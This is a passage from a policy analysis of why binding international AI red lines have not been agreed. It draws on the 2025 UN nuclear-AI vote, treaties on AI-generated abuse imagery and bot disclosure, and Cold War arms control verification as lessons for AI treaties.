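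Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. The Assembly adopted a resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Its disarmament committee had earlier approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). This was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

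The table compares the votes of the nine nuclear-armed states with their statements on human control, some of which they made after the vote.

| State | Statement on human control | Vote in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" (2026) | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human political control "at all times" (2022) | Against |
| France | Human control of all critical actions (2022, with the US and UK) | Against |
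| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

Seven of the nine have endorsed the principle in some form, and none of the nine voted for the resolution.

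States that opposed the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) were not refusing much. It demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines saying that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". These states could inform others about their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The text was not binding, and Mexico told the committee that it had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism.

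The resolution's demand for human control and oversight is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use the weapons, but it still allows AI in the wider system. If a program scanned satellite images for missile launches and an officer checked each alarm before passing it on, a government could fairly claim to have kept human control and oversight. The American promise of a human in the loop already seems to require something similar. On an ordinary reading, accepting the resolution would therefore have required little change from the United States. It may have required more from China, which had made no equally detailed promise.

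#### What the nuclear states said about their votes

France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States after the committee vote on 31 October. It gave one reason for opposing the text: the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence of their *Explanation of vote* (2025) repeats the three countries' commitment to human control of every action critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision.

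A defender of the race explanation could argue that "benefits" meant military benefits. A state that detects an attack sooner has more time to respond, so the three governments may have wanted to protect AI systems that give earlier warning than an adversary's. If they expected the resolution to lead to limits on such systems, they would have seen it as a threat to a military advantage. But two American allies made nearly the same complaint without voting against the text, so the complaint alone did not require a vote against. Australia wanted more on the opportunities of AI and voted in favour, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

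The three governments were willing to blame China when they thought it was the problem. In the same statement, they cited one nuclear-weapon state's "significant and opaque build-up" as a reason for opposing other resolutions. Three days later, the American delegate told the committee that China was engaged in the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Neither statement connects China with the vote on AI. The omission is better evidence than silence usually is, because the delegates were already using the argument on other subjects.

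Russia gave fuller reasons. Its delegate said that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He called the initiative premature and said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions because the issues were "extremely sensitive". The objection about definitions has some merit. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear states is less convincing because, as of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

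China's abstention is harder to explain. In the same debate, its delegate objected to a passage on nuclear transparency in a Japanese resolution, saying that transparency measures should be voluntary and depend on each country's conditions, and that uniform standards were unrealistic. Mexico's text included a request that nuclear states publish their doctrines, so China may have abstained for a similar reason. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, and secrecy helps to protect it. That motive would come from nuclear rivalry rather than fear of losing an AI race.

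#### A dispute between nuclear states and the rest

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The votes best fit the nuclear divide. Washington and Moscow were on the same side, while Beijing joined neither the supporters nor the opponents. If US–China rivalry had decided the outcome, at least one of the two countries would probably have supported the text and used the other's refusal against it.

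Disarmament politics probably explains much of this. The resolution begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its main demand applies "pending the total elimination". Nuclear states often oppose resolutions with such language. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, find it unsurprising that every nuclear state abstained or opposed the text, and link the votes to long-standing concerns about regulating these states' use of nuclear weapons.

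Mexico, which began consultations in July, had already made concessions. Egypt voted in favour but complained that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and that nuclear states "still elected to turn their back". In June 2025, Bruun and colleagues report, Guterres made a simpler proposal, urging all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. An agreement limited to that commitment would be a clearer test of the rivalry explanation than a resolution covering the whole command system and the elimination of nuclear weapons.

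In the 2025 vote, the United States rejected a text that would have required little of it, and judging from the record, China was not the reason. The vote does not prove that the United States and China would refuse a narrow, binding ban on AI launch authority. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

A ban on AI-generated abuse images meets all three conditions more clearly than a ban on AI launch authority. Neither country's military needs such images, and making them would not help any laboratory develop better models. Both countries also punish people who produce and distribute them.

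Since 2003, American federal law has covered computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. A separate offence covers obscene images even if the child does not exist. Free-speech protections leave a gap in the law, though. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier, broader ban on virtual images on those grounds. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protected a man's possession of obscene AI-generated images in his home, although the charges for producing and distributing them could go ahead. China bans pornography, and its law on the protection of minors forbids making, distributing or possessing sexual material that involves them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI also prohibit obscene output.

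In 2002, long before they worried about AI, the United States and China both ratified a protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child that binds its parties to criminalise the production and distribution of child pornography. The protocol defines this as "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity, or of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes. "By whatever means" is broad enough to include an image made by AI. The definition does not explicitly require the child to be real, though a state could argue that "a child" means a real one.

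The protocol bans a result, whatever tool produces it, just as the Biological Weapons Convention bans a weapon. It is not an AI red line in the sense of the Global Call, because its drafters were not writing about AI and it places no duty on developers. Even so, it supports the prediction that a ban can bind both powers if it requires them to give up little.

#### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

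The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime is a better test, because states negotiated it while the United States and China were openly competing in AI. Russia proposed the treaty, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with China in favour and the United States against. Both countries then took part in the talks, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024.

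The convention requires each party to make it a crime to produce, distribute, seek out or possess child sexual abuse material through a computer system. Its definition includes visual material that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under 18 in real or simulated sexual activity. The offence can therefore cover AI-generated pictures, although the article does not mention AI.

But each party may limit the offence to material that shows an existing person. A country that does so must still criminalise the use of AI to turn a photograph of a real child into an abuse image, but the treaty does not require it to criminalise an AI-generated image of a child who does not exist. A party may also limit the offence to visual material, which would exclude AI-generated text.

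The option helps states whose constitutions protect some fictional images as speech. The United States had the same difficulty with the Council of Europe's earlier cybercrime convention, from 2001, which also covers realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. When it ratified that convention in 2006, it reserved the right to apply this part only as far as its Constitution allowed. China is not a party to the 2001 convention, so competition with China does not explain the reservation.

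More than 60 signatories, including China, Russia and the European Union, signed the treaty in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty remains open for signature until the end of 2026 and takes effect 90 days after 40 parties have ratified it.

The convention does more than ban abuse images, so the American decision in Hanoi should not be read as a refusal to ban them. It also helps governments collect electronic evidence for one another, including evidence of many crimes it does not list. Human rights organisations and technology companies warned that authoritarian governments could use these powers against journalists and dissidents. The Biden administration shared some of those worries but still joined the consensus in 2024. Distrust of Russia and China was part of the objection, but it concerned what they would do with police powers. Nobody argued that banning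 abuse images would make the United States fall behind in AI.

The convention therefore counts, with qualifications, as a binding AI rule that demanded little of states, although it is not called one. It binds the states that ratify it once it is in force, and its terms cover at least some AI-generated images. However, it applies to the people who make or share the images and does not require AI companies to prevent their models from generating them. States could agree on it partly because they wanted other things from the treaty, above all help with investigations. A separate treaty on AI-generated images would have given governments much less in return for the work of negotiating it.

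### AI that passes itself off as human

China already has national rules against undisclosed AI. Since January 2023 it has required providers to label chat services that imitate a person's way of speaking if the public might be misled. In September 2025 it added more detailed labeling rules for AI-generated content, including hidden labels in the files.

The United States has relied mostly on state laws, which are narrower. Since 2019, California has made it illegal to mislead people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to tell customers they are talking to AI if they ask. A later California law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable user could be misled. Federal rules against deceptive business practices may cover some of the remaining cases, but they don't generally ban AI that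 pretends to be human. The condition about existing law is therefore only partly met.

A duty to disclose that customers are dealing with an AI hardly slows development, since the developer can add a notice without changing the model. It might reduce sales if customers prefer to think they are dealing with a person, but it would do so in both the US and China.

Intelligence services and armies are the main obstacle to a ban on undisclosed AI. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts during the Covid pandemic to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Researchers and technology companies have repeatedly found networks of fake accounts that they linked to China. AI can run many more such accounts and have them answer people convincingly. A ban that applied to governments would take away a tool that both powers have reason to value, and neither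 would expect the other to admit to breaking it. Both would give up little under a ban that exempted secret government operations, but it would permit some of the most harmful deception.

Countries would give up little by banning only commercial chatbots that pose as people, but more by banning all such systems. The race explanation, or at least a broader version about rivalry between intelligence services, can explain why there is no full ban, but not why there is no commercial one.

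#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to a binding international rule on disclosure. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. It negotiated the treaty with the EU and several non-European countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but without China. The United States signed in September 2024, on the day the convention opened for signature. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members.

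On disclosure, each party "shall seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with AI rather than a human, "as appropriate for the context". Both phrases weaken the duty, because a government could say it had complied if it tried and failed, or if it thought disclosure unnecessary in some setting.

The convention handles bans in a similar way. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" are needed for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considered banning AI that scores citizens for their behaviour, but concluded that ordinary privacy law was enough, would meet this requirement without banning anything.

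The treaty has no list of prohibitions for several reasons, and China's participation cannot be one of them. The drafters chose a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. They also had to accommodate governments with very different approaches. The EU was writing its own list of banned applications for the AI Act, while the United States resisted placing the same obligations on private companies as on public authorities. The compromise lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence altogether.

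China's absence made American caution more reasonable for bans that would slow AI development, because a treaty that bound the United States and its allies but not China would be the worst case for a government that fears falling behind. The race explanation does not work for a rule that a customer-service chatbot must identify itself, because an American company would lose nothing to a Chinese military or research project by obeying it. The negotiators could have adopted that rule without the qualifications but did not, and differences over regulation among friendly governments seem to be enough to explain why.

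### Why a rival might still refuse a cheap ban

One reply is that a ban that barely restricts a government can lead to others that restrict it much more. That worry best explains China's hesitation before the Lima statement, and the Mexican resolution suggests it was realistic, because within thirteen months the narrow statement was being used to support a broader rule. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima sentence about launch decisions, encouraged other governments to make similar declarations, and then demanded human control over the whole command system.

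However, the fear of precedent supports the race explanation much more strongly for China than for the United States. In 2024 China was worried about further American demands, so its concern rested on rivalry. The 2025 demand came from Mexico, with the support of more than a hundred states, and the United States and Russia both opposed it. Michael Kratsios's warning against a drift towards global governance also concerns precedent, but his objection to international authority does not depend on China.

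Another objection is that a binding ban would invite inspections of secret launch procedures. An inspector could learn how quickly orders reach a missile crew, or which communication links an attacker should cut first. This objection does depend on rivalry, because such information is most dangerous when an adversary has it.

But states can make a ban binding without giving anyone a right to inspect, as they did for biological weapons. The Global Call for AI Red Lines seeks enforcement, which helps explain why a government might hesitate over its version, but not why nobody adopted a version without inspections. The objection to inspections also does not explain the votes on Mexico's resolution, which created no inspectors. It does not apply to a ban on abuse images either, because each country's police enforce such a law against its own residents.

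Nuclear strategists reply more specifically that an enemy may be less willing to attack a country if it is unsure how that country would respond, and that a treaty ruling out automatic retaliation would remove some of that doubt. This reason is also based on rivalry, but a nuclear rivalry that goes back to the Cold War.

The reply applies better to Russia, which reportedly still has the Soviet Perimeter system, than to the United States. Washington has announced that a human will stay in the loop in all cases, so it has given up most of the ambiguity about whether a machine could decide to launch. It may still want to hide how its officers reach and carry out a decision. The request to publish doctrines "operationalizing" human control could have covered this, but the text let states withhold details when their security required it. A ban on automatic launch would not require states to disclose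 such details.

Political promises are also easier to abandon than treaties. A government might willingly disclaim automatic launch today but still want to keep the option in case its rival adopts a much faster system in ten years. On this view, the prohibition is a small sacrifice now but may become a larger one. The worry is coherent, and it depends entirely on having a rival. Treaties can allow for it, though. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under such a clause, a state that obeyed the ban could leave once the danger appeared, although a rival that cheated in secret might gain an advantage before then.

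The last reply is that nobody works hard for a ban that changes nothing. Diplomats have limited time, and ministers get little credit for prohibiting what no government intends to do. This is plausible for undisclosed chatbots, which countries can regulate on their own. It also helps explain why states dealt with abuse images through a large cybercrime treaty that offered them other benefits. But if this reply is right, the lack of agreement is explained by indifference rather than US–China rivalry.

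Indifference does not explain the nuclear vote very well either. A government that thought Mexico's text was harmless but pointless could have voted for it without giving anything up, or abstained, as Japan did. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it and explained why, so they had objections, even if these were not about an AI race.

A more informative test would be a short treaty that bans states from letting an AI system decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It would not require disarmament or inspections, would not cover the rest of the command system, and would let states withdraw. That would remove most of the reasons the nuclear states gave in New York. If Washington and Beijing still refused, fear of what a small concession might lead to would be a much better explanation than it is now.

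## US–Soviet arms control during the Cold War

Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed binding limits on nuclear tests, missile defences, biological weapons and nuclear missiles. They did so while aiming nuclear weapons at each other and arming opposite sides in several wars. Their hostility was at least as deep as that between Washington and Beijing in 2026, so anyone who attributes the lack of AI red lines to rivalry alone has to explain why rivalry didn't prevent those treaties. The usual answer is that the superpowers could check on each other in ways that would not work for AI. This is partly right, but it makes the obstacle rivalry combined with poor verification.

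### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed, and it is the Cold War case that best fits the race explanation. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, endorsed a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the authority would have had a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy, including the facilities and materials needed for bombs. It would have done the dangerous work itself instead of mainly inspecting others. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan explains that the planners thought an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a threat.

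President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties to the plan. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would first prohibit nuclear weapons and only afterwards consider how to make sure states obeyed. He also refused to give up the veto.

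The order of the steps mattered as much as the veto, because each government's plan would have left the other exposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept international control while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

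Neither side changed its position in the following six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

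If the aide was right, the Soviet Union had reason to refuse a freeze even if it trusted the Americans to keep their word, because it was behind and wanted to catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model has the same result when only the laggard wants to race, and some American analysts think China is in that position on AI. However, the Department of Energy's account relies mainly on American records, and it also reports that Washington never considered concessions on the main parts of its proposal.

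Early efforts to put nuclear weapons under international control did not fail for lack of proposals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven made between July 1944 and June 1946, starting with one from the physicist Niels Bohr. Some writers now want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to meet some of the same obstacles.

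### What each side gave up, and how the other checked

Seventeen years passed between the Baruch Plan and the first major treaty. The table shows the state of the rivalry when each treaty was signed or opened for signature.

| Treaty | State of the rivalry | What the two sides gave up | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | Nine months after the Cuban missile crisis | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each with its own instruments |
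| Biological Weapons Convention, 10 April 1972 | Vietnam War | All biological weapons | No provision for checking |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I interim agreement, 26 May 1972 | Vietnam War, with American mines in the harbour of a Soviet ally | Nationwide missile defence, and new missile launchers beyond set limits for five years | Satellites and other national means |
| INF Treaty, 8 December 1987 | Soviet war in Afghanistan, but improving relations | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections as well as satellites |

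The test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect without inspections. Talks to end all nuclear tests began in 1958, but instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three and suspected that inspectors would spy. The two governments then left underground tests out of the treaty. They could ban atmospheric tests without inspections because those tests release radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible.

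The treaty limited both militaries, which could no longer test their largest bombs or study explosions in the atmosphere. But it did more to keep fallout out of the air than to slow the arms race, since each country carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground.

### Missile defence and SALT I

The 1972 agreements are harder to reconcile with the race explanation, because they limited the weapons on which each country's survival might depend. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first and survive a weakened retaliation. Its rival would respond by building more missiles to overwhelm the defence. In this security dilemma, limiting defences could make both sides safer.

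Hostility delayed the talks but did not end them. They were about to start in 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and they opened in November 1969 instead. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, President Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong and the other ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally that received much of its aid by sea. Soviet leaders condemned the mining but did not cancel the summit. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements on 26 May.

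The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Even if all 200 interceptors had hit their targets, they could not have stopped an attack with well over a thousand missiles. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site.

The treaty also banned the development of certain systems, such as missile defences based in space or at sea. This ban most resembles a red line on building dangerous AI. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that it applied only once a prototype left the laboratory for field tests, partly because satellites could not detect earlier work. AI development has no comparable moment because developers build and test a model inside the same buildings. A similar rule would therefore permit nearly everything that a red line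 on development is meant to stop.

Each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check that the other was complying. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor, and a joint commission met to discuss doubts about compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989.

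*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with similar American–Soviet talks in 1964, which failed to produce a freeze. The paper attributes the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile sites without entering its territory. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers of missiles, so a freeze would no longer lock in an American lead. Satellites may have made agreement possible while Soviet growth made it attractive to Moscow, and two cases aren't enough to separate these causes.

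#### What SALT I left out

The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited missile launchers but not warheads. The United States was already adding warheads without adding launchers, by replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target. It put three warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650. Its 496 submarine-launched Poseidon missiles typically carried about ten each, or nearly 5,000 in all. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with missiles that carried up to ten.

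Both governments had discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970, but each proposed a version the other was bound to refuse. The American version required on-site inspections. The Soviet version permitted tests, which the Soviet Union still needed and the United States had already carried out. The agreement then limited weapons that satellites could count, and the two countries kept competing in areas that satellites could not monitor, including the number of warheads on each missile.

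An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If it limited the number of chips in a data centre, developers could put more effort into algorithms that get better results from each chip. The limit would slow progress for a time, but inspectors could report full compliance while the models became much more capable.

#### Limits that suited both competitors

The United States and the Soviet Union could sign arms control agreements while still competing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to reduce arms, make war less likely and gain an advantage at the same time. Coe and Vaynman summarise him as arguing that Washington favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An American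 government that wants "dominance" in AI could therefore still agree to a limit that it thought suited it.

In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a limit on a weapon they might want later, even though a rival that secretly built a working shield could have threatened their survival. Both had spent heavily on missile defences and continued to research them, and President Reagan revived the idea of a nationwide shield in 1983. Sceptics can reply that the defences hardly worked, and limiting them was certainly a smaller sacrifice than banning missiles would have been. Many members of Congress opposed missile defence, and the United States completed only one site, in North Dakota, which it closed within months.

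### The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It covers a whole class of weapons, as an AI red line would cover a class of systems. It has no inspectors, but a party that suspects another of a violation may complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

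The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention and kept its official records. At about the same time, it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

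The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme, and this is usually taken to show that a ban without inspections is worthless against a determined rival. The convention may even have made cheating more attractive, since the cheater would be the only major power with such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the treaty had not even removed the fear of a rival's secret programme, as it was meant to, because it gave neither side a way to show that it was complying.

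The race explanation still has trouble accounting for the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding ban that two bitter rivals signed without any provision for verification. The United States could accept this because it had nuclear weapons, and Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them. Undetected Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it did not leave the United States unable to defend itself. The Soviet Union may have signed because it expected to cheat.

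A similar unverified ban on AI was therefore possible in 2026, at least for uses that neither power valued much. It would have met the definition of a red line but not the demands of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which calls for enforcement. An unverified ban on superintelligence would be far more dangerous, because a government that believed the winner would gain a permanent advantage could not wait seventeen years for a defector to reveal cheating.

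### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

Most arms races end without a treaty, although both sides would save money by agreeing to the same balance of power without racing for it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could let inspectors see enough to prove that it was not cheating. They think states refuse because the same inspections would help a rival attack them or compete more effectively.

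Their model has one state that promises not to build a weapon and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to build the weapon costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher discovers it with probability τ. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than after being caught. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ, which is less than 1, measures how much they care about the future. The watched state will keep its promise when

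$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

The left side is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. A finished weapon is always detected in the model, so λ appears on both sides.

For example, let δ = 0.9, *S* = 2, *G* = 5 and *k* = 0.1. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the watcher needs to discover at least 31% of failed attempts, and if the chance is 40%, it needs to discover at least 91%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring than one that takes years, even if both are equally powerful.

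Inspections can raise τ, but they can also make the inspected state easier to attack. Inspectors who visit a missile base, for example, might learn where its defences are weak. If that would make an attack more attractive to the inspecting state than the agreement, the inspected state has to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement therefore also needs a level of inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating but not enough to help an attacker, which is possible when the trade-off is mild but not when it is severe.

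In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the watched state was cheating, however much that state wanted to cheat. The watcher would see cheating at once and respond as it would have without a treaty, so the treaty would leave it no weaker. This contradicts the claim that distrust alone prevents agreement. However, the model assumes that a state that has kept its promise can respond as quickly as one that never made it. An AI company that had dismissed its researchers and put its data centres to other uses might need months to start again, and a rival could use that time to get ahead.

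#### The INF Treaty as a test

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) are Coe and Vaynman's best evidence. Older treaties covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The INF missiles were smaller and moved on trucks, so the two sides needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. Soviet officials thought the Americans would use the inspections to find weaknesses in Soviet weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

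In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides solved much of this by demanding less of each other. Each would permanently watch the gates of one missile factory on the other's territory. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged that the inspections would catch enough. By June 1991, the two countries had together destroyed 2,692 missiles.

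Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 complicates this account. He wanted better relations and lower military spending, so he might have accepted inspections that his predecessors would have refused on the same terms. Coe and Vaynman reply that Soviet leaders had come to think inspectors would embarrass the armed forces by exposing waste and incompetence, but would hardly affect the balance of power. The two explanations are compatible, because a leader who wants a deal has more reason to question generals who say inspectors are too dangerous.

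### Whether inspectors could check an AI treaty

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to build or similar to civilian technology, and more dangerous when the same site contains other secrets. AI meets most of these conditions, but to what extent depends on the red line.

Inspections to verify a ban on AI launch authority would expose secret launch procedures. A ban on very large training runs would be easier to check. Such runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so satellites can find most of the data centres. But satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, and a data centre training a banned model looks like one serving a shopping site.

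Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Tristan Volpe applied the trade-off to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces, which is one reason states let them in. AI inspectors would learn far more, because they might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. They therefore think an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the Global Call proposes, would not work for the large general-purpose models on which many AI applications are built.

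Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that governments could make checking large AI projects no harder than the verification problems nuclear arms control had managed, but only with substantial preparation. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check how chips are being used without revealing private data. Such a method would serve the same purpose at a data centre as the INF sensor did at a missile factory. But the INF negotiators knew what a banned missile looked like, and experts still disagree about which features of a training run make a model dangerous.

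Vaynman and Volpe would prefer to make military AI easier to recognise. Governments and companies could agree to give it special hardware, separate networks or a digital mark that inspectors could read. Rockets provide a precedent. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had, for their own reasons, put the missiles in hardened silos and left the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

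However, a mark is useful only on systems that a government admits to having, since a secret military model would not carry one. Vaynman and Volpe recognise that their plan requires that cheating bring no large or lasting advantage and that the first state to build AGI be unable to eliminate its rivals. Neither condition would hold in the winner-takes-all race that many American supporters of racing describe. If those supporters are wrong, arms control becomes easier even without better inspections.

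In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth also thought that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that limits on specific uses might succeed. In their reading of history, states accept a ban when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value and when practical conditions, including verification, are right. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas drew on the nuclear record and emphasised shared norms and organised groups of experts. The Global Call has the beginnings of such a group, since some AI researchers in both countries already support red lines, but it lacks governments that want the group's advice.

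### How far the comparison holds

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, rejects the optimistic reading of the Cold War. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. The growth in warheads after SALT I and the Soviet biological programme support his argument, but the INF Treaty counts against it, since a whole class of missiles was destroyed under inspection. The treaty collapsed after the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation and complaining that China was not bound, but by then it had worked for about three decades.

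The treaties also benefited from an earlier crisis and more time for negotiation. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders on both sides in 1962, while no AI accident has yet brought Washington and Beijing close to war. Talks on the test ban took five years and those on SALT I took two and a half, but only fifteen months passed between the Global Call and December 2026.

Rough parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreement in 1972, but it was not always necessary. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many nuclear warheads, yet Moscow signed the test ban, which allowed underground tests and so left it able to catch up. China might likewise accept a red line that left it free to catch up in ordinary AI, even if it would refuse a general slowdown.

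A more serious problem is that AI is hard to count. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) recalls that American officials in the 1950s overestimated first Soviet bombers and then Soviet missiles. Satellites helped to correct the second mistake. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues write, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. A government that overestimates its rival's AI may have no equivalent of satellite photographs to reassure it. Researchers can measure chips and electricity, but SALT I showed that the easiest things to count may not be the important ones.

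Governments owned the missiles, but companies own most of the leading AI systems, which makes a treaty harder to enforce and gives it richer opponents. Private ownership does not rule out inspections, though. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a Utah factory owned by Hercules, a private company. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which the United States and China both belong, has allowed inspections of private chemical plants since 1997. Vaynman and Volpe point out that companies may want to join a regime if members get access to valuable markets. However, inspecting an AI laboratory might expose its most valuable secrets, which inspections of chemical plants can usually avoid.

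AI's civilian value is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, since inspectors would no longer have had to tell military trucks from civilian ones. No country would have accepted such a ban. A ban on large data centres would be easy to check for the same reason, but countries would lose nearly as much from it. Negotiators have to find a narrower limit that inspectors can still check, and inspectors need to see more as the limit gets narrower.

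### What survives of the strong version

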